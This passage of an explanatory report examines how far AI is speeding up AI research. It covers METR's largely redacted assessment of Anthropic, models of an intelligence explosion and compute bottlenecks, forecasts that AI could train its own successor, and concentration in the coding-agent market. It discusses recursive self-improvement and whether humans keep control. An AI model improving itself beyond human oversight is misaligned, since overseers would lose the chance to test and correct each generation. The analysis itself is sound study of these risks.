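Agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. Early evidence of their skill at execution came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The benchmark doesn't test whether they can choose a question or design a study, since both were already done for each paper.

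To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Anthropic then gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

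Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researchers 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. Every model was tested on the same moments, so the increase is real progress. But Anthropic chose moments when it already knew the researcher had gone wrong, and it says the test is not a fair comparison of people and models.

If a researcher makes a good choice nine times out of ten, the test would cover only the one bad choice. A model could do better than the researcher in most of those cases and still badly damage the project if it made all ten decisions. Another weakness is that the judge, a copy of Claude, may favor the kind of step Claude would suggest.

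In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

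Anthropic argues that good ideas matter less than people tend to think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, and fix it. Agents are good at this work. In one alignment research project, they even designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

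This argument is plausible for most working days, but a few decisions may matter more than it implies. Choosing which large training run to fund takes little time, but a bad choice can waste months of computing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The measures so far describe parts of the research process. METR tried to find out whether the models themselves are improving faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while the company was preparing to go public.

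Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR couldn't freely use those models or explore Anthropic's systems.

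METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR relied publicly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast these numbers rose across models from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

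Anthropic's recent rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got a lower estimate of 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The newest models are also harder to compare because scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum.

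Unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. The unreleased models also help explain why METR's estimate is higher than the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

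METR guesses that AI assistance causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

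METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, so the acceleration METR measured came from people and agents working together. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life", early hints that AI could soon make such contributions alone.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check the most important parts of this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

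The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, other measures of progress within the company, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. It also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so the public can inspect the argument about benchmark scores but can't check METR's claim about the cause.

METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes a company's redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

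There is still reason to take the result seriously. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their expectations are therefore less likely to have biased the result upward.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

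The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

METR has also tested publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Future estimates may therefore be less certain than this one, even with the same access.

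### Do the measurements conflict?

A fourfold gain for each researcher can be consistent with a twofold gain for the whole company, because Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to software development, where faster coding turns review into a bottleneck.

If 80% of the work on a 100-hour project becomes ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, those 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

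The table shows the overall speedup for several shares of the work.

| Share of the work that gets faster | That part 4 times faster | That part 10 times faster | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Suppose people spend two-thirds of the time between an idea and a result working, and the rest waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes their work four times faster, the whole process goes twice as fast. Anthropic's staff could then be right about their own output even if the company's progress only doubled.

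The law also shows that the work Claude leads can't explain a doubling by itself. Even if that 26% took no time, research would go only 1.4 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, the remaining 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That is believable, since Claude at least collaborates on most of it.

OpenAI's results fit the same pattern. Agents that handle most checks on training runs but fail at most complex inference coding will speed up some steps a lot and others very little. A project that needs both kinds of work will move at a pace closer to that of the slow steps.

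Amdahl's law is only a rough guide because it applies to a fixed amount of work, whereas researchers with agents may choose different projects or start a second experiment while the first is running. The speedup it gives also can't be compared directly with METR's figure, which measures growth in benchmark scores. Those scores rise partly because companies train their models with more computing power, and that source of growth did not speed up.

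### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to infer from METR's result how much AI speeds up the people at Anthropic. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In her account, a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, and researchers improve only the methods.

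Let $c$ be the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total pace means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2 - c}{1 - c}$$

The factor is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of earlier progress, and 3 if it supplied half. This matches Cotra's estimate of roughly 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

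Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

$$\sqrt{L \times X}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labor and $X$ is the computing power for experiments. If $X$ stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at a guess of about ten. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff say that their internal models now make them about 12 times as productive.

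The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff figure has all the problems of the earlier polls, and Cotra's depends on the assumption that labor and experiments are equally important. Under that assumption, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labor, before she allows for ideas getting harder to find. It would take 4 times as much if labor mattered twice as much as experiments, and 16 times as much if labor mattered half as much.

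Cotra's formula also differs from Amdahl's law, under which waiting for experiments sets a hard limit on how much faster research can go. In Cotra's formula, extra labor always helps, because people and agents with more time can plan better experiments and get more out of the same computers. Details of Anthropic's bottlenecks would help show which description is more accurate, but the company redacted METR's analysis of them.

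## Would faster AI research keep accelerating?

AI research will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. According to a calculation from September 2026, this feedback is below that threshold but rising. METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether research will keep accelerating, because a company can speed up once and then stay at the higher speed.

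### The feedback model

The argument goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design still better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now often use the term to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

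Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the usual way of modeling this idea to the economist Charles Jones, who studied how research drives economic growth. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let $L$ be the amount of research labor. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

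where $\dot A$ is the change in $A$ per unit of time and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

If people do the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as $A$ rises. But if AI does the research, labor grows along with the software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Replacing $L$ with a multiple of $A$ gives

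$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth therefore speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows this for $\beta = 0.5$, assuming the first doubling of $A$ takes one year.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of $A$ | about +7% | none | about −7% |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 14 years |

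Crossing the threshold does not necessarily cause an explosion. With $\lambda = 0.6$, software must become about a thousand times better before its growth rate doubles. The strength of the acceleration depends on how far $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

The model also leaves out the part of Good's argument about intelligence. Ord points out that the model describes a growing supply of AI labor, which may not be getting smarter. Smarter AI could strengthen the feedback, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one.

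### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ the returns to research effort, or $r$. In many fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI might still be above the threshold because its workforce could grow much faster than the number of human scientists.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of $r$ for three subfields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but for two of the three, the 90% interval includes values well below 1.

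Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, then calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. Averaging across the three subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of $A$ takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

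This calculation assumes that $r$ stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, the tenfold speedup would take almost two years, which is slower but would still be an enormous change.

The estimates of $r$ may be too high because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. They may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training. The measure of labor is crude too, since it counts people who published papers in each subfield. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimates, warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate's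 data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize".

The 17 months also leave out any jump in speed at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens, that is enough for

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 20 \text{ million}$$

There could plausibly be 2 million to 200 million AI systems working as researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies. Millions of expert AI researchers could therefore speed up progress immediately, unless they had to wait for computers to test their ideas.

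### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running the AI that does the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this to the model by replacing labor $L$ with a combination of labor and experimental computing power $K$:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

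Here $\gamma$ is the weight of computing power, and $\sigma$ measures how easily labor can replace it. If $K$ stays fixed while AI labor grows with $A$, the condition for continued acceleration depends on $\sigma$.

| Value of σ | Can labor replace computing power? | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Yes | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | Partly | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | Only up to a limit | β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

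In the example with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, progress accelerates if labor can easily replace computing power. In the middle case with equal weights, $(1-\gamma)\lambda$ is only 0.3, so the same process fades. Cotra used this case to estimate how productive Anthropic's researchers have become.

When $\sigma$ is below 1, even unlimited labor can't raise research effort above a ceiling. If the two inputs have equal weight and today's effort counts as 1, the ceiling is

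$$F_{\max} = 0.5^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The ceiling on research speed is about 30 times today's speed for $\sigma = 0.83$, but only 2 times for $\sigma = 0.5$. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the same ceiling for $\sigma = 0.83$. At 30 times today's speed, ten years of progress would take four months. A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large burst of progress. Progress would begin to slow at the ceiling, because research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

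Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ by studying OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, one can probably substitute for the other easily. This method gave $\sigma = 2.58$, which is above 1.

But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu took this into account, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

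Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data included only 27 yearly observations and no direct records of research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate put experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs at 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

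The history of AI offers some evidence against a hard limit. The amount of computing per researcher has varied enormously. If progress required computing and the number of researchers to grow together, a shortage of one should have stopped it by now. Davidson found this argument persuasive when a reader raised it, but less persuasive if large experiments are the scarce input.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports the concern about large experiments. It reports that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most computing power to discover and test. The Transformer, for example, helps large models far more than small ones. A company might reject such an idea after a small experiment because the benefits would be barely noticeable at that scale.

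There are two good replies to the argument that a fixed supply of computers would limit AI research. First, better researchers could learn more from small experiments. If AI could reliably predict a large model's behavior from experiments on models a thousandth of its size, the same computers could test a thousand times as many ideas. Second, companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger and larger models. With a fixed supply of computers, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a small scale.

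### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress has become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

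They measure AI capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

$$r \times 6.5 \times x > 1$$

The first quantity, $r$, is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a model's score rises as algorithms improve, which is 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7. The third, $x$, is how much each extra point increases research effort.

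The threshold for $x$ is therefore about 0.15, or 15% more research effort per point. At that level, one extra point makes algorithms about 15% better, which adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

To see how close the company is, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's staff poll, in which the median researcher reported a fourfold gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

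$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point, so AI progress did not sustain its own acceleration over that period. The real figure is probably lower, because the staff likely overestimated their gains and their labor is only one part of research. By the same arithmetic, reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff have since reported a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. But those models are presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, and each additional point of capability raises the gain needed to meet the threshold.

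The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate of threefold a year, but they also cite a newer one of tenfold. The tenfold estimate would raise $r$ to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which the current 9% would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower $r$ and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

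The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Suppose productivity rose to only 1.4 times its original level over the first 12 points, then to 4 times its original level over the last four. The early points would have added about 3% each and the recent ones about 30% each, twice the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

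### The case for a software-driven explosion

Forethought, a research organization, has made the most detailed case that better software alone could keep AI research accelerating. Building chip factories takes years, but a company can use better AI in its own research almost immediately.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, which include gains from growing computing power, so better software would have to replace those gains as well.

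Davidson and Houlden based these odds on four main quantities: the initial speedup when AI takes over the research, the returns to research, the diminishing value of adding more researchers at once, and the distance to the limits of what software can do. A large initial speedup could compress three years of progress into one even without further acceleration. This helps explain why the 60% can be higher than the chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration, which Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts at roughly 50%.

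Better AI can also design better chips and help build more of them. The same work puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 65% for feedback through chip technology alone and 80% through chip production alone. These processes are slower, but they would relieve a shortage of computing power.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of feedback, including higher economic output that pays for more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This shows how strongly the feedback loops can reinforce each other, but the simulation can't forecast what would happen as real limits took effect.

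One of those limits is political. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more computing power, such opposition would slow it.

### The case for a slowdown

Even if the computers are available, agents may run out of easy improvements. METR tested this by having an agent speed up the training code of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. In the feedback model, adding more AI labor would then soon have little effect. But the result comes from one agent run on one task, and a more capable agent may find improvements this one missed.

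AI might also help with only some parts of the work, and some of those, such as making training code faster, offer limited gains. Progress would speed up briefly and then depend on the parts that AI can't yet improve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. There is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

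Training data could cause a similar problem. The supply of text from the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may take a laboratory experiment. AI could therefore become much better at AI research and programming while improving slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. However, it could become broad if a narrow system discovered a much better way for models to learn.

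John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that there has been a sharp break with the past. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026), he points out that researchers have for years used older models to help build new ones, and that attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps. Two months later, OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping to produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents' contributions may no longer be so minor.

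### How short can each cycle get?

In the simple feedback model, if $\lambda$ is above $\beta$, $A$ becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, a company must build a better system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

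A thought experiment from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why it matters. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The same researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, and after that speed doubles every three months. It never becomes infinite, but it grows 16-fold every year.

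Ord proves that a singularity is impossible if there is a minimum generation time, no matter how much each cycle improves the system. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger proportional gain than the last, and he considers this kind of explosive growth more likely than a singularity.

Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Companies could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and an agent can rewrite its harness within hours. But quick changes to the same model may eventually stop producing gains, as seemed to happen in the harness experiments. A longer time between models would also give people more chances to test each one before it helped build its successor.

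### Forecasts and company targets

The best-known forecast comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He said someone could tell such a system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do the whole job autonomously.

OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to build an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. It also said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that any decision to proceed must depend on whether people can keep control.

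| Source and date | Prediction or target | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot survey, August 2025 | 20% (experts) and 8% (expert forecasters) by 2029 | A threefold acceleration in the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | AI that can build its successor without human help |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Target of March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
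| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Mid-2028 if the trend continues | AI that can complete research projects lasting months |

Only the METR survey directly addresses acceleration, and it predates most of the recent speedup. Clark could be right about automation even if progress then slowed, because each generation may be harder to improve than the last, even for an AI that can build its successor.

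The prediction in the last row extends METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time. That length has recently doubled roughly every three months. If it started at 12 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 6,000 hours by June 2028, or roughly three years of full-time work. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach about 1,300 hours, or eight months of work. Either length would cover many research projects, but a system that fails half the time would still need someone to notice the failures.

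## Who gains economically, and does power concentrate?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's products take about 70% of the $34 billion business market for coding agents, up from roughly a quarter a year earlier. This concentration of sales may not give the two companies lasting power, because customers still change suppliers and cheap open-weight models are gaining users. Young programmers looking for a first job may be losing out, although economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

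### Market shares and revenue

The $34 billion estimate comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026). Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. It combined its own market analysis with a survey of nearly 400 US managers who control AI budgets (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). The 2025 figures below are approximate, and two of them are calculated from Menlo's growth rates.

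| Annualized business spending on AI coding tools | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | $1.0 billion | $24.0 billion |
| All other tools | $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion |

Estimates of the size of the AI coding agent market vary widely. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* puts it at $9.8–11.0 billion in April 2026. But according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report, Claude Code alone passed $10 billion in annualized revenue that month. Gartner probably defines the market more narrowly. Claude Code's annualized revenue was about $2.5 billion in February and exceeded $14 billion by June.

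Codex has since grown faster than Claude Code. An outside tracker estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code. OpenAI reported 20 million weekly Codex users later that month, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them work for businesses that pay OpenAI a lot.

Claude Code's lead looks even larger on public GitHub, where Amplifying attributes 83% of visible agent output to it. That figure overstates Claude Code's market share because many rivals' work leaves no visible mark.

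A lead in coding doesn't automatically extend to other products. In a survey of 162 companies reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 33% ran their own agents mainly on OpenAI's platform, 24% on Google's and only 11% on Anthropic's.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

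$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo estimates that in one year Anthropic's share of business spending on API access to models rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These three shares alone raise the index from about 2,800 to about 4,100. But the index doesn't measure how secure the leaders are, and Google lost more than half its share despite its enormous resources.

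### Why AI favors large suppliers

Developing a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. If development costs $F$ and each unit of use costs $c$, the average cost of selling $q$ units is

$$\frac{F}{q} + c$$

so the company that sells most can charge least. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, Menlo puts annualized spending on model development at $102.5 billion. That equals 58% of everything businesses spend on using AI.

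The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examine this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They find fierce competition among the leading developers, but warn that economies of scale could later concentrate the market. They also worry about companies that own several stages of production, as Anthropic and OpenAI do by selling both models and coding tools.

### First use of new models

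An AI company can use a new model before its customers can. Anthropic's research staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026, but outsiders other than selected partners could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 was released on June 9, more than two months later.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, describes extensive internal use before release. Anthropic benefited from this use, but only to a limited extent. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress came five months later and also covered newer models.

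Safety problems can reduce this advantage. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra before its release because of early evidence that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, and most of the freed computing power went to other models.

### Who can afford OpenAI's inference budget?

In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The table converts these figures, and October's higher ones, into yearly costs, assuming 250 workdays.

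| OpenAI researcher | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $150,000 |
| Heaviest tenth, August | $7,000 or more | $1.75 million or more |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| Heaviest use, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

Even the smallest of these sums is more than the median US software developer earns in a year, which was about $133,000 in 2024.

The managers in Menlo's survey oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, an average of about $10 million each. That budget would pay for the agents of 67 people at OpenAI's August median, 17 at its October median, or fewer than six at the August rate for the heaviest tenth of users. Many companies spend far less. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has 6,000 customers who spend at least $100,000 a year.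 A customer spending $100,000 a year couldn't pay for the agents of one median OpenAI researcher.

Large technology companies and well-funded startups can match this spending, at least for small teams. Most universities and ordinary software companies can match it for a few people at most.

OpenAI may pay less than these customer prices. But when computing power is scarce, every token its researchers use is one it can't sell, so the real cost may be close to what customers pay.

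How much people use agents depends on more than money. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median researcher in the same organization. Some people seem comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them sparingly. A small company with a few such people might get more from a modest budget than a larger company whose staff rarely delegate.

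### Owning both the model and the tool

The toolmaker Cursor depends on its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI supply many of the models in its product while competing with it through Claude Code and Codex (IDC, 2026). They therefore influence Cursor's costs and when it gets better models.

Suppose a month of heavy use costs an AI company $60 to provide, and it charges other toolmakers $150 for the same tokens. If it sells its own coding agent for $120, it earns $60 per customer. An independent toolmaker that matches that price loses at least $30 per customer, a situation economists call a margin squeeze.

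Cursor's finances are consistent with such a squeeze. The Information reports that Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning it spent $1.23 to provide the service for every dollar of revenue. But startups often accept losses to grow, so this doesn't prove that Cursor's suppliers priced unfairly. Its revenue kept rising and reached about $4 billion a year by June, according to Amplifying. Anthropic also depended on Cursor for a time, as Cursor reportedly once accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue.

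Cursor responded by building its own models, called Composer, from open-weight models by the Chinese company Moonshot. SpaceX then acquired Cursor. In its August announcement, Cursor (2026) said the acquisition would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, and with it stronger and cheaper models.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, reported that OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12 because of the acquisition. A toolmaker that tries to reduce its dependence on suppliers by joining one of their competitors may lose those suppliers.

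Other toolmakers' combined sales nearly tripled in a year. But Cursor, which leads that group, now belongs to a company that develops its own models, so the independent part of the market is smaller than Menlo's $10.1 billion suggests.

### Usage data

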